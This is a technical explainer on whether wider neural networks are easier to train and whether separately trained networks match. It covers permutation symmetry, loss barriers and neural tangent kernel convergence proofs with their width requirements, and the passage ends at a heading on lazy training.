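# Are wider neural networks easier to train, and do independent training runs of wide networks match?

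## What the claim says and what it could mean for two runs to match

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure tunes until the function's outputs fit a set of examples. The network passes each input through a series of layers made of simple units, or neurons. Layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers, and the number of units in a layer is its width. Researchers widely believe that wider networks are easier to train. Some also conjecture that two wide networks, trained separately from different random starting weights, end up as essentially the same network. Both claims are vague without definitions of "easier" and "the same".

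A very small network is enough to fix the terms. It takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should output 1 when exactly one of them is 1. This is the exclusive-or problem (XOR), a classic test because no network without hidden units can solve it. A hidden layer of width two can:

$$h = \sigma(Wx + b), \qquad f(x) = Vh, \qquad W = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{bmatrix}, \quad b = \begin{bmatrix} 0 \\ 0 \end{bmatrix}, \quad V = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 1 \end{bmatrix}.$$

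Here σ replaces every negative number with zero, and a unit that uses it is called a rectified linear unit, or ReLU. One hidden unit computes max(0, x₁ − x₂) and the other computes max(0, x₂ − x₁). Their sum is |x₁ − x₂|, which is the correct output in all four cases.

Training starts from small random weights and measures the training loss, for instance the average squared difference between the outputs and the correct answers. Gradient descent then computes how the loss changes with each weight and moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers it. The learning rate sets the size of the step. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) does the same using a few randomly chosen examples at a time. A run is one such training of a network, with its own random starting weights and order of examples. In a network with hidden units, the loss as a function of the weights is not a simple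 bowl, and a run can stall at a point where no small step lowers the loss, even though better weights exist elsewhere.

### Three meanings of "easier to train"

"Easier to train" can refer to reliability (a larger share of runs reaches low training loss), speed (runs get there in fewer steps), or tolerance (a wider range of learning rates and other settings works). A wide network can be easier to train in one sense and harder in another. For example, it might reach zero loss from every random start, but only with a learning rate so small that it needs more steps than a narrow one.

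The belief is much older than the theory that people now cite for it. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1985), in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, the report that set out backpropagation, the standard way of computing gradients, already had evidence on speed. Yves Chauvin, a student in their laboratory, trained XOR networks of different widths at one learning rate. The average number of presentations fell from about 245 with two hidden units to about 120 with 32, and up to about 40 units the results followed the formula

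$$P = 280 - 33 \log_2 H,$$

where P is the number of presentations and H the width. Each doubling of the width thus saved 33 presentations, while roughly doubling the arithmetic in each one. Rumelhart and his co-authors reported the same trend in virtually all their simulations.

They also had an example of reliability. A network with two hidden units can add a pair of two-bit binary numbers, but about half of the runs got stuck. One hidden unit fed into the other, and if the wrong one took over the low-order digits, the carry could not reach where it was needed. With one spare hidden unit, every run succeeded. The report has less evidence on tolerance. Chauvin varied the learning rate only at a width of eight, where raising it cut training time from about 450 presentations to about 68 before still higher rates made training unstable. This effect was larger than the one he got from width.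 If the best learning rate differs between widths, any comparison of widths at a single rate partly measures the choice of rate.

A decade later Lawrence, Giles and Tsoi (1996), in *What Size Neural Network Gives Optimal Generalization?*, generated data from a random network with 10 hidden units and trained new networks with 10 to 50 hidden units on it. They ran each width from ten random starts, with 500,000 updates per run. With 2,000 training points, networks with 40 units had the lowest average training error. No network reached zero error, although 10 units were in principle enough. With 20,000 points, the larger networks' advantage shrank when Lawrence and colleagues compared the best of the ten runs instead of the average, and they expected it to vanish given enough restarts. On this evidence, width mostly made poor runs rarer rather than leading to a better optimum.

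None of this concerns generalisation, which is performance on new examples. *Overfitting in Neural Nets*, by Caruana, Lawrence and Giles, showed that networks with excess hidden units generalise well if training stops early, contrary to the "conventional wisdom" that they generalise poorly.

By 2014, researchers commonly observed that networks larger than a task requires are easier to train. Livni, Shalev-Shwartz and Shamir (2014), in *On the Computational Efficiency of Training Neural Networks*, listed using such networks among the tricks that make training work, and tested the effect. They passed random 150-dimensional inputs through a random ReLU network with 60 hidden units, then trained new networks with 60, 120, 240 and 480 hidden units to reproduce its outputs. SGD converged much faster on the larger networks.

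Livni and colleagues also had an argument for the extreme case, where the last hidden layer has n units, at least as many as the m training examples. For almost any random choice of the earlier weights, the n × m matrix of hidden outputs should have rank m. Some choice of output weights then produces any desired answers on the m examples. Finding those weights with all the others frozen is a convex problem, so it has no bad local minima. Livni and colleagues acknowledged that this holds only for networks so large that they will overfit. *On the Quality of the Initial Basin in Overspecified Neural Networks* (2015) offered a looser intuition that more weights mean more potential directions of descent, so gradient descent is less likely to get stuck. It described this intuition as hard to formalise.

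The best-known practical case from those years supports a different claim, that wide networks take less time per update than deep, thin ones. *Wide Residual Networks* (Zagoruyko and Komodakis, 2016) studied residual networks, image classifiers in which each block of layers adds a correction to its input. The trend at the time was to make these networks very deep and thin. A 40-layer network, four times as wide as the original design, made slightly fewer errors than a 1001-layer thin one with a similar number of weights (4.53% against 4.92%) on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. It also trained eight times faster, measured by the time a graphics processor needed for one update. Graphics processors can do the work within a large layer in parallel, but they must go through a thousand thin layers in sequence. The speedup doesn't measure how many updates training takes, and the comparison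 changes depth as well as width, so it doesn't isolate the effect of width.

### How the belief is cited today

Since 2018, the belief that wider networks are easier to train has usually been supported by citing theory on the neural tangent kernel (NTK), a measure of how strongly a training step on one example changes the network's output on another. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) cites two NTK papers for the statement that "Conventional wisdom maintains that wider architectures are easier to optimize." *The Role of Symmetry in Optimizing Overparameterized Networks* (Sareen, Pedramfar and colleagues, 2026) opens by stating that overparameterised networks consistently train faster than smaller ones, and names NTK theory as a major explanation. *Conjugate Learning Theory* (2026) describes a "prevailing consensus" that overparameterisation enables effective optimisation,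 but adds that real networks often behave in ways the NTK does not capture.

In this literature, "overparameterised" usually means that a network has more weights than it needs to fit its training data. Sareen and colleagues instead use it to mean that a network is wider than it needs to be to represent a given function, as in the experiments above with 60-unit and 10-unit targets.

The NTK theorems cited for the claim that wider networks are easier to train don't fully support it. A typical example, *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks* (Du, Zhai and colleagues, 2018), proves that gradient descent on a two-layer ReLU network reaches zero training loss at a guaranteed rate if the network has enough hidden units and no two inputs are parallel. This result applies to networks beyond some width, but it doesn't compare a network of width 200 with one of width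 100, which is what "wider is easier" means to someone choosing a width.

### Four ways in which two runs can match

After citing the conventional wisdom that wider networks are easier to train, Ainsworth and colleagues asked whether they are also easier to connect to one another. Ease of training does not settle this, because many settings of the weights can fit the same training data equally well. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that the setting training reaches may depend strongly on the random start, so successful runs could all end with different weights.

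Two training runs match in their outputs if the resulting networks give the same answer for every input. Equal accuracy is a weaker condition, since two classifiers that each mislabel one image in ten may mislabel different images.

Two runs match in their representations if their hidden layers, each taken as a whole, carry similar information. A layer's representation of an input is the list of its units' activations. One test is whether a linear map turns one network's activations into the other's. Another common measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares which pairs of inputs have similar activations in each network.

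A stricter standard asks for a partner for every single neuron. The order of the units in a layer is arbitrary, so this comparison has to allow for reordering. Take the XOR network above and swap its two hidden units with the permutation matrix P:

$$P = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad W' = PW = \begin{bmatrix} -1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad b' = Pb = \begin{bmatrix} 0 \\ 0 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad V' = VP^{\top} = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 1 \end{bmatrix}.$$

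Reordering the units in a hidden layer with a permutation matrix P changes the weights W but not the network's function, provided the next layer's weights are reordered to match. The two reorderings cancel because the activation function σ acts on each unit separately and PᵀP is the identity. This property is called permutation symmetry, and it gives a layer of n units n! equivalent orderings. For a three-layer network of width 512, Ainsworth and colleagues count about 10³⁴⁹⁸ equivalent settings of the weights, and which of them a run reaches is purely a matter of chance. Neurons in two networks can be matched by recording the activations z of both networks on the same inputs and finding the permutation P that minimises the total of ‖z_A − P z_B‖². If the remaining difference is small, the neurons correspond one to one.

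The last kind of match concerns the loss landscape, the training loss as a function of all the weights. Write θ_A and θ_B for the complete weights of two trained networks with about equal loss L. The loss barrier between them is

$$\max_{0 \le \lambda \le 1} L\big((1-\lambda)\theta_A + \lambda\theta_B\big) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(L(\theta_A) + L(\theta_B)\big).$$

The barrier measures how far the loss rises on the straight line from one network to the other. If it is close to zero, the two networks are linearly mode connected, and averaging their weights still gives a working network. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (Ito, Yamada and colleagues, 2025) uses a variant that subtracts the weighted average of the two end losses at each point λ, which makes a difference only if those losses are unequal.

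None of the four meanings has to imply another, and the XOR network shows most of the reasons. The original network and its swapped copy agree on every input, and their neurons correspond perfectly. Yet halfway between them the entries of W and W′ cancel, so the output is 0 for every input and the loss is ½. The barrier is therefore ½, and it disappears once P puts the units back in order.

Reordering the units does not always help. Multiplying W by nine and dividing V by nine again leaves the function unchanged, but each unit's activations are now nine times those of its partner. At the midpoint between the two networks, the weights are 5W and 5V/9, so the output is 25/9 times too large and the loss is about 1.6.

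Two networks can also produce the same outputs with different internal representations. For example, a second exact solution of XOR has hidden units max(0, x₁ + x₂) and max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), with output weights 1 and −2.

| Input | Correct output | Hidden activations, first solution | Hidden activations, second solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
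| (0, 1) | 1 | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| (1, 1) | 0 | (0, 0) | (2, 1) |

The first network's hidden layer has identical activations for (0, 0) and (1, 1), and the second network's has identical activations for (1, 0) and (0, 1), so no linear map turns either layer's activations into the other's. Averaging the two networks' weights gives a loss of about 0.53, whichever way their hidden units are paired. The networks' outputs agree on the four training inputs, but at (½, ½) the first network outputs 0 and the second outputs 1.

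Extra width opens a further possibility, which Sareen and colleagues describe as splitting a neuron. Copy one hidden unit and divide its output weight between the copies, half and half or 0.9 to 0.1, and the function stays the same. In matrix form, W becomes MW and V becomes VM⁺, with

$$M = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad M^{+} = \begin{bmatrix} \tfrac12 & \tfrac12 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{bmatrix}.$$

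Suppose one XOR network of width three contains two copies of the first unit, and another contains two copies of the second. Their outputs are identical and a linear map connects their hidden layers, but no reordering matches all their neurons. The barrier between them is still only 1/32 when the neurons are ordered so that only the two extra copies are mismatched, a sixteenth of the barrier in the swapped pair. Something similar happens in trained image classifiers, where Ito and colleagues could average very wide networks without matching any neurons, with a small loss of accuracy.

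A low-loss line between two networks does not guarantee equal outputs either. If a hidden layer has more units than there are training examples and its weights are frozen, as in the argument by Livni and colleagues, many different sets of output weights fit the examples exactly. Since the output is linear in those weights, every point on the line between two such sets also fits the examples exactly. The two networks have identical hidden neurons and zero barrier between them, but they can still give different answers to an input outside the training data.

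## The proof that very wide networks reach zero training loss

Researchers cite the neural tangent kernel (NTK) theorems to support the belief that wider networks are easier to train. The proofs track the network's outputs during training, rather than its weights, because the squared loss is a simple bowl as a function of the outputs, with its lowest point at the correct answers, but not as a function of the weights. Since a training step acts on the weights, a proof must show how that step changes the outputs. The NTK describes this relationship.

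### How the error changes during training

Take a network with one hidden layer of width p:

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{p}} \sum_{j=1}^{p} a_j\, \sigma(w_j \cdot x).$$

The hidden weights w_j start as independent draws from a standard normal distribution, and each output weight a_j starts at +1 or −1 with equal probability. The factor 1/√p keeps the starting output about the same size at every width, because a sum of p terms with random signs grows like √p.

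Suppose there are n training inputs x_i with labels y_i, and the loss is half the sum of the squared errors. The residual r is the vector of those errors, so r_i = f(x_i) − y_i. Gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, moves the vector θ of all the weights according to

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = -\nabla L = -\sum_{k=1}^{n} r_k \nabla f(x_k).$$

By the chain rule, the output on x_i changes at the rate ∇f(x_i) · dθ/dt. The labels stay fixed, so the residual obeys

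$$\frac{dr_i}{dt} = -\sum_{k=1}^{n} K_{ik}\, r_k, \qquad K_{ik} = \langle \nabla f(x_i), \nabla f(x_k) \rangle, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \frac{dr}{dt} = -K r.$$

The n × n matrix K is the neural tangent kernel on the training inputs. Its entry K_ik measures how strongly a correction on example k also moves the output on example i. The equation is exact for a network of any width, but it is hard to solve because K depends on the weights, which change during training.

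For the two-layer network, K at the start of training is an average over neurons:

$$K_{ik} = \frac{1}{p} \sum_{j=1}^{p} \Big[ \sigma(w_j \cdot x_i)\,\sigma(w_j \cdot x_k) + \sigma'(w_j \cdot x_i)\,\sigma'(w_j \cdot x_k)\; x_i \cdot x_k \Big].$$

The product of the two σ values comes from training the output weights, and the part with the derivatives σ′ comes from training the hidden weights. For a ReLU, σ′ is 1 when the unit is active and 0 when it is not. The hidden-weight part is then x_i · x_k times the fraction of hidden units that are active on both inputs. Sutherland (2023), in the lecture notes *Neural Tangent Kernels*, works out the limit of that fraction in an infinitely wide network. For two inputs at an angle φ it is (π − φ)/2π. If both layers train and the inputs have length 1, the whole kernel tends to

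$$K^{\infty}(\varphi) = \frac{\sin\varphi + 2(\pi - \varphi)\cos\varphi}{2\pi},$$

which is 1 for identical inputs and about 0.6 for inputs 49 degrees apart.

### An example with two training points

Two such inputs, 49 degrees apart, give a very wide network the kernel

$$K = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 0.6 \\ 0.6 & 1 \end{bmatrix}.$$

Assume for now that K stays constant. Its eigenvectors are (1, 1), with eigenvalue 1.6, and (1, −1), with eigenvalue 0.4. Each eigenvector is a pattern of error that shrinks without mixing with the other, so

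$$r(t) = c_1 e^{-1.6t} \begin{bmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{bmatrix} + c_2 e^{-0.4t} \begin{bmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{bmatrix}.$$

The error that the two examples share falls to 1% of its starting size at t = ln(100)/1.6 ≈ 2.9, but the error in the difference between their outputs takes until t = ln(100)/0.4 ≈ 11.5 to fall that far. If the labels are 1 and 0 and the network starts with outputs of zero, then at t = 2.9 its outputs are about 0.84 and 0.15. Their average is almost right, but they are still too close together.

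When training takes discrete steps with learning rate η, each update multiplies the shared error by 1 − 1.6η and the other error component by 1 − 0.4η. Any learning rate above 1.25 makes the shared error grow. The best choice is η = 1, which shrinks both components to 0.6 of their size at each step and brings them below 1% of their initial size in ten steps.

The smallest eigenvalue of K, λ_min, sets the slowest rate. If K stays constant during training, the length of the residual at time t is at most exp(−λ_min t) times its starting value. Moving the two inputs closer together raises the off-diagonal entry towards 1 and lowers λ_min towards 0. If the inputs coincide, λ_min is 0, and no network can fit both labels if they differ.

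### The steps of the proof

In a real network, K is random at the start and changes during training, so the proof has to show that its smallest eigenvalue stays bounded away from zero throughout. Du and colleagues showed this for a two-layer ReLU network with fixed output weights and inputs of length 1. They then extended the argument to training both layers, which increases the required width by a logarithmic factor.

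The proof begins with the kernel at the start of training. Each of its entries is an average over p independent neurons, so it differs from its infinite-width limit by a sampling error. For two inputs 60 degrees apart, for example, a third of all possible ReLU units are active on both. In a sample of 100 units, the observed fraction typically differs from a third by about 0.047, and in a sample of 10,000 by about 0.0047. The gap between the starting kernel and its limit shrinks like 1/√p. *On Generalization in Bilevel Least Squares with Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2026) gives a version of this result that holds simultaneously for a whole grid of inputs, with an error of order √(ln p / p).

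Du and colleagues proved that the smallest eigenvalue of the limiting kernel, λ₀, is positive for ReLU units whenever no two training inputs are parallel. A width of order (n²/λ₀²) log(n/δ) then ensures that the smallest eigenvalue of the starting kernel is at least ¾λ₀, with probability at least 1 − δ. If λ₀ were zero, the error along its eigenvector would persist, but the rest would still shrink. *On Generalization in Bilevel Least Squares* describes a positive λ₀ as necessary because the training error otherwise "never decays", which is strictly true only of the error along that eigenvector.

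The next step bounds how far a neuron can move. The gradient for one neuron's weights carries the factor 1/√p, and its speed at time s is at most √n ‖r(s)‖/√p. If the squared error decays like exp(−λ₀s), adding up the speed over all of training gives

$$\| w_j(t) - w_j(0) \| \;\le\; \frac{2\sqrt{n}\,\| r(0) \|}{\lambda_0 \sqrt{p}}.$$

With two training points, λ₀ = 0.4 and a starting residual of length 1, the limit on each neuron's movement is about 7/√p, or 0.07 at a width of 10,000. The network still learns because each of the p neurons moves by about 1/√p and its contribution to the output is scaled by 1/√p, so the total change in the output does not shrink with width.

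Such small movements leave the kernel almost unchanged. A ReLU unit affects the hidden-weight kernel only through the inputs on which it is active. A unit that moves by at most R can switch on or off for an input only if w_j · x_i was within R of zero at the start, which has a probability of at most about 0.8R. If every neuron stays within a distance R of order δλ₀/n², so few units switch that the smallest eigenvalue remains above λ₀/2. The residual equation then gives

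$$\frac{d}{dt}\| r \|^2 = -2\, r^{\top} K r \;\le\; -\lambda_0 \| r \|^2, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \| r(t) \|^2 \le e^{-\lambda_0 t} \| r(0) \|^2.$$

### How the proof avoids circularity

The argument so far is circular. The bound on how far the neurons move depends on the error decaying exponentially. That decay depends on the kernel staying close to its starting value, which happens only if the neurons move little.

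The proof avoids circularity by considering the first time a neuron could move too far. The kernel is safe as long as every neuron stays within a distance R of its start. If the error decays exponentially, no neuron can travel farther than a distance R′. R does not depend on the width p, while R′ shrinks like 1/√p, so R′ is smaller than R when the network is wide enough. Now suppose that some neuron eventually reaches distance R, and let T be the first time this happens. Up to T, every neuron was within R of its start, so the kernel was safe and the error decayed exponentially. No neuron can therefore have travelled farther than R′ by time T. Since R′ is smaller than R, this contradicts the assumption that a neuron was at distance R at time T, so no neuron ever gets that far.

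The required width comes from the condition R′ < R, which Du and colleagues worked out as

$$p \;\gtrsim\; \frac{n^6}{\lambda_0^4\, \delta^3}.$$

For gradient descent with discrete steps, the proof uses induction over the steps instead of the first-exit argument. With a learning rate η of order λ₀/n², every step multiplies the squared error by at most 1 − ηλ₀/2.

### Deep networks and the linear approximation

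Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, had already introduced the kernel for fully connected networks of any depth. They proved that as the hidden layers become infinitely wide, the kernel at the start of training converges to a fixed limit that depends only on the depth, the activation function and the variance of the starting weights. They also proved that the kernel stays at this limit for any fixed training time. For inputs on a sphere and any activation function that is not a polynomial, the limiting kernel has no zero eigenvalue. These results hold in the limit where the layers go to infinity one after another, and they don't give a width at which the approximation becomes good. Du and colleagues studied a much simpler network, but their result gives an explicit finite width and holds for unlimited training time.

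Jacot and colleagues compared the infinite-width limit with finite networks. In a network of depth four, 200 training steps visibly enlarged the kernel at a width of 500 but hardly changed it at 10,000. When they trained networks of width 50 on four points, the average and spread of the outputs across ten random starts were already close to the infinite-width prediction. On 512 handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, the three largest eigenvalues of the kernel (scaled by the number of examples) were 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078. By the formula from the two-point example, error along the first eigenvector should fall to 1% of its initial value at t ≈ 100, and error along the second only at t ≈ 4,300. They tested the second direction with networks of width 100, 1,000 and 10,000, and wider networks followed the predicted path more closely.

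Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, turned this picture into a statement about the whole network. They replaced the network with its first-order approximation around the starting weights θ₀:

$$f^{\text{lin}}(x; \theta) = f(x; \theta_0) + \nabla f(x; \theta_0) \cdot (\theta - \theta_0).$$

This model is linear in the weights, though not in the input x, so its kernel is constant. For the squared loss, its training path has an exact formula. The theorem assumes that the limiting kernel's smallest eigenvalue is positive and that the learning rate is below 2/(λ_min + λ_max), which equals 1 in the two-point example. The outputs of the real network and the linear model then differ by at most order 1/√p throughout training. The proof first shows, much as above, that training converges and the kernel stays stable. It then bounds the difference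 between the solutions of two differential equations with nearly equal kernels.

The two-layer case shows where the 1/√p comes from. If the second derivative of σ is at most β, Sutherland shows that

$$\left| f(x; W) - f^{\text{lin}}(x; W) \right| \;\le\; \frac{\beta}{2\sqrt{p}}\, \max_j |a_j|\; \|x\|^2\, \| W - W_0 \|^2,$$

where the last factor is the sum of the squared movements of all the neurons. There are p neurons and each squared movement is of order 1/p, so the sum does not grow with width and the error shrinks like 1/√p.

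Lee and colleagues then trained fully connected, convolutional and wide residual networks of practical size on MNIST and CIFAR-10, including a version of CIFAR-10 with only horses and planes. The linear models tracked the real networks closely. Predictions from a network's own starting kernel were better than those from the infinite-width kernel, which suggests that at these sizes the kernel's random starting value mattered more than its change during training. The experiments favoured the theory by using learning rates small enough for gradient flow to be a good approximation. With the cross-entropy loss, which is common in classification, some outputs keep growing late in training, and any existing gap between the linear model and the real network became much larger. These tests show that finite networks can train almost linearly. Later experiments test whether they do so under ordinary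 training settings.

The theorem of Lee and colleagues also holds under the standard parameterisation, which puts the 1/√p into the starting weights instead of the formula for the output. The learning rate must then be divided by the width. *Wide neural networks with general weights* (Celli, 2026) proves that the random initial output approaches a Gaussian at the rate 1/√p for many distributions of the starting weights besides the normal.

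### How much width the proofs require

The first explicit width requirement grew as n⁶, where n is the number of training points. For 1,000 points, that is 10¹⁸ neurons before any constants. Du and colleagues had used only the simplest concentration inequalities and expected better tools to lower the requirement.

Allen-Zhu, Li and Song (2019) proved convergence for networks with many layers whose width is polynomial in n, the number of training examples, according to *From Sublinear to Linear* (Aich, Aich and Wade, 2025). *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification* (2025) reports that Cao and Gu (2019) needed a width of order n⁷ for SGD. Proofs for shallow networks soon required a lower power of n. In *Towards moderate overparameterization*, Oymak and Soltanolkotabi (2019) proved convergence once the number of weights exceeds about n², which means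 a width of about n²/d for inputs of dimension d. They noted that real networks often fit their data perfectly with a number of weights that is only a constant multiple of n.

*Subquadratic Overparameterization for Shallow Neural Networks* (Song, Ramezani-Kebrya and colleagues, 2021) lowered the required width below n² while training all layers from the starting weights that practitioners use. Other proofs had reached a width linear in n, but only by training a single layer or using starting weights that keep the network close to its linear approximation. *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (Tsipory, Gaash and colleagues, 2026) lists the smallest earlier width requirements under the standard parameterisation as $n^{5/3}$ for shallow networks, from Song and colleagues, and n² for deep ones, from Nguyen and Mondelli (2020).

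| Result | Network and training | Required width | With n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | two-layer ReLU, gradient descent | n⁶ | 10¹⁸ |
| Cao and Gu | deep, SGD | n⁷ | 10²¹ |
| Oymak and Soltanolkotabi | two-layer, gradient descent | n²/d | 10⁶/d |
| Nguyen and Mondelli | deep, gradient descent | n² | 10⁶ |
| Song and colleagues | two-layer, gradient descent | $n^{5/3}/d$ | 10⁵/d |
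| Tsipory and colleagues | two-layer, noisy gradient flow | n² | 10⁶ |
| Tsipory and colleagues | deep, noisy gradient flow | n³ | 10⁹ |

The table leaves out constants and logarithms and treats λ₀ and δ as fixed. This makes the theorems look stronger than they are, because λ₀ can be very small when some training inputs are nearly identical.

Some classification results need far less width. Ji and Telgarsky (2020) required a width of only a power of log n for two-layer ReLU networks with the logistic loss. *Optimal Rates for Generalization* cautions that their argument relies on a scaling property that deep networks lack. *Global Convergence and Error Propagation in Neural Gradient Flows* (2026) reports that Chen and colleagues (2021) used a different argument to reach a power of log n and log(1/ε) for deep networks, where ε is the target error. Their theorem assumes that a margin separates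 the classes. The theorems in the table don't assume this and cover even random labels, which partly explains why they need so much more width.

Work from 2025 and 2026 has mostly relaxed other assumptions instead of lowering the exponent of n. One exception is *Checkable NTK Positivity and Finite-Width Gradient Descent for Scalar- and Vector-Valued PINNs* (2026), which improves the dependence on λ₀ for networks trained to satisfy differential equations. It tracks the gradients of the outputs directly instead of the kernel built from them. This removes a factor of 1/λ₀ from the required width, which then grows as 1/λ₀³.

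The proof by Tsipory and colleagues requires a larger width than earlier proofs, but it allows the weights to leave the neighbourhood of their initial values. They add random noise and a term that pulls the weights towards zero to gradient flow, and use the noise to show that the kernel's smallest eigenvalue stays positive even then. In their experiments with noise, the gradients of the outputs turned substantially away from their initial direction. While the noise is on, it keeps the expected loss above a positive value. For two-layer networks, they also prove that the loss reaches zero with high probability if the noise stops at a suitable time.

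Aich and colleagues use a width condition that does not grow with n. However, they assume that the starting kernel is positive, that it changes slowly within some region, and that training with a fixed learning rate stays inside that region. The older proofs used enormous width to guarantee the last two assumptions. *Convergence of Gradient Descent for General Neural Network Architectures* (2026) allows a network to mix wide and narrow layers, but it proves only that gradient descent comes near a stationary point (where the gradient is zero), which need not have zero loss.

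### A computer-checked version

Proofs of this kind combine results from several fields, and each result has its own conditions and constants. *Verifying and Strengthening Neural Tangent Kernel Theory* (Zhu, 2026) gives the whole argument in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Such checking can be useful even for well-known proofs. For example, the movement bound in Du and colleagues' paper lacks the factor of 2 in the version above because one line uses the decay rate of the squared error for the error itself, a mistake that changes only a constant.

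The network has two layers, the 1/√p output scale and fixed biases (constants that each unit adds to its input), and is trained with the squared loss. The activation function must be bounded and smooth, which allows tanh, an S-shaped function, and excludes ReLU. Zhu starts the network with p/2 random neurons and an exact copy of each, and gives each pair output weights of +1 and −1. The pairs cancel, so the network outputs zero at first and the residual starts at −y. The theorem assumes that λ₀ is positive and does not prove this for any particular distribution of starting weights. The assumption would fail, for example, if all the starting weights and biases were zero and there were more training points than input dimensions, because the tanh kernel would then reduce to the inner products of the inputs and have a zero eigenvalue.

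If the width is large enough, then with probability at least 1 − δ the gradient flow exists, is unique and satisfies

$$\| r(t) \|^2 \le \| y \|^2 e^{-\lambda_0 t / 2}.$$

The circular step was the last to be resolved. The version Zhu first submitted for review assumed the bound on each neuron's movement, but the final version derives it with a first-exit argument like the one above.

Zhu calculated the required widths for tanh networks with random inputs of length 1 and δ = 0.01:

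| Training points | Input dimension | λ₀ (estimated) | Width for the starting kernel to be close to its mean | Width for the kernel to stay stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 8 | 0.048–0.066 | 1.8–2.7 × 10⁸ | 2.5–5.4 × 10¹⁵ |
| 32 | 16 | 0.054–0.086 | 3.9–9.0 × 10⁸ | 1.0–5.5 × 10¹⁶ |

The theorem needs the larger of the two widths. With the constants for tanh, and with labels of about size 1, the stability condition works out to

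$$p > \left( \frac{672\, n^2}{\lambda_0^2} \right)^2.$$

For 16 points and λ₀ = 0.05, this is about 4.7 × 10¹⁵. The factors 1/λ₀⁴ and n⁴ are 160,000 and 65,536. For comparison, a perfect fit to 16 points exists with only about 16 hidden units, according to the argument by Livni and colleagues.

Zhu also found that the first of the two conditions is stricter than necessary. In tests with a fixed tolerance, a sharper measure of how much the neurons' contributions vary made the estimated width for that step 36 to 121 times smaller. This does not reduce the width required by the stability condition, which is millions of times larger, so Zhu describes the theorem's practical reach as narrow.

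### What the theorem implies about adding width

The theorem supports one version of the conventional claim, that very wide networks train reliably. The width that Du and colleagues require grows as 1/δ³, where δ is the probability of failure, so a larger width permits a smaller δ. In the Lean-checked version, the required width depends on δ only through a logarithm. Neither result shows that narrower networks fail more often, because the conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Networks trillions of times narrower routinely reach zero training loss.

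Past the threshold, the limiting kernel and its λ₀ are the same at every width, so the guaranteed rate does not depend on the number of hidden units, as Du and colleagues point out. The theorem therefore does not support the claim that each increase in width speeds up training.

Wider networks have some advantage at the start of training because the kernel is an average over neurons. The smallest eigenvalue of an average of kernels is at least the average of their smallest eigenvalues. The starting kernel of a network with p + 1 neurons is the average of the p + 1 kernels that result from leaving out one neuron at a time. The expected smallest eigenvalue therefore never falls as the width grows, and by the same reasoning the expected largest eigenvalue never rises. On average, the slowest-shrinking part of a wider network's error starts out shrinking faster, and the network can use a higher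 learning rate. But both eigenvalues approach fixed limits, and the gain still available from widening beyond p neurons is at most of order 1/√p.

In an experiment that fits this account, Du and colleagues trained networks of several widths on 1,000 random points with random labels, using the same step size for all of them. Wider networks converged faster, and their neurons moved less. They suggested that this is because a wider network's kernel is more stable and so has a larger smallest eigenvalue. This may well be right, but the experiment used widths far below the 10¹⁸ at which their theorem starts to apply.

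In an MNIST test by Jacot and colleagues, by contrast, smaller networks appeared to converge faster than wider ones. They explained that a narrow network's kernel grows during training, which has the same effect as raising the learning rate. They added that a wide network's more stable kernel should tolerate a higher learning rate. The kernel theory thus allows extra width to both speed up and slow down training at moderate widths, and the convergence theorem does not determine which effect is larger.

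The guaranteed rate is also a poor estimate of the actual one. Marreddy and Liu (2026), in *Label-NTK Alignments and A Tighter Convergence Bound in the NTK Regime*, trained a five-layer convolutional network on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. The bound based on the smallest eigenvalue stayed nearly flat while the real loss fell quickly. That bound must hold even in the worst case, where all the error lies along the slowest eigenvector. In the two-point example, this happens when two similar inputs have opposite labels, but in real data similar inputs usually have similar labels. Marreddy and Liu found that the squared component of the labels along an eigenvector is roughly proportional to the square of its eigenvalue, so little of the error is in the slow directions. They used all the eigenvalues to derive a bound that closely matches the training curve. This bound also depends on the limiting kernel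 and not on the width.

Under the standard parameterisation, wider networks can appear to train faster because the kernel grows with width, and the decay rate that Tsipory and colleagues prove is proportional to the kernel. Suppose extra width makes the kernel in the two-point example ten times larger. The eigenvalues become 16 and 4, and under gradient flow the two errors fall to 1% at about t = 0.29 and t = 1.15. But the highest stable learning rate also drops, from 1.25 to 0.125, and training at the best rate still takes ten steps.

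Aich and colleagues kept the learning rate at 0.001 while comparing networks of different widths on a two-class version of MNIST. Their network of width 1,024 left the region around its starting weights, with a final drift of 1.870. Halving the learning rate reduced the drift to 0.158 and restored the conditions for fast convergence.

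## Theories of wide networks whose features change during training

The NTK convergence proofs work because each neuron in a very wide network hardly moves. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, traced this effect to the scale of the network's output rather than to width itself. They called it lazy training, in which the loss falls a long way while the model stays close to its linear approximation around the starting weights. Almost any model trains this way if its output starts near zero and is multiplied by a large factor.

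### Lazy training as a matter of scale

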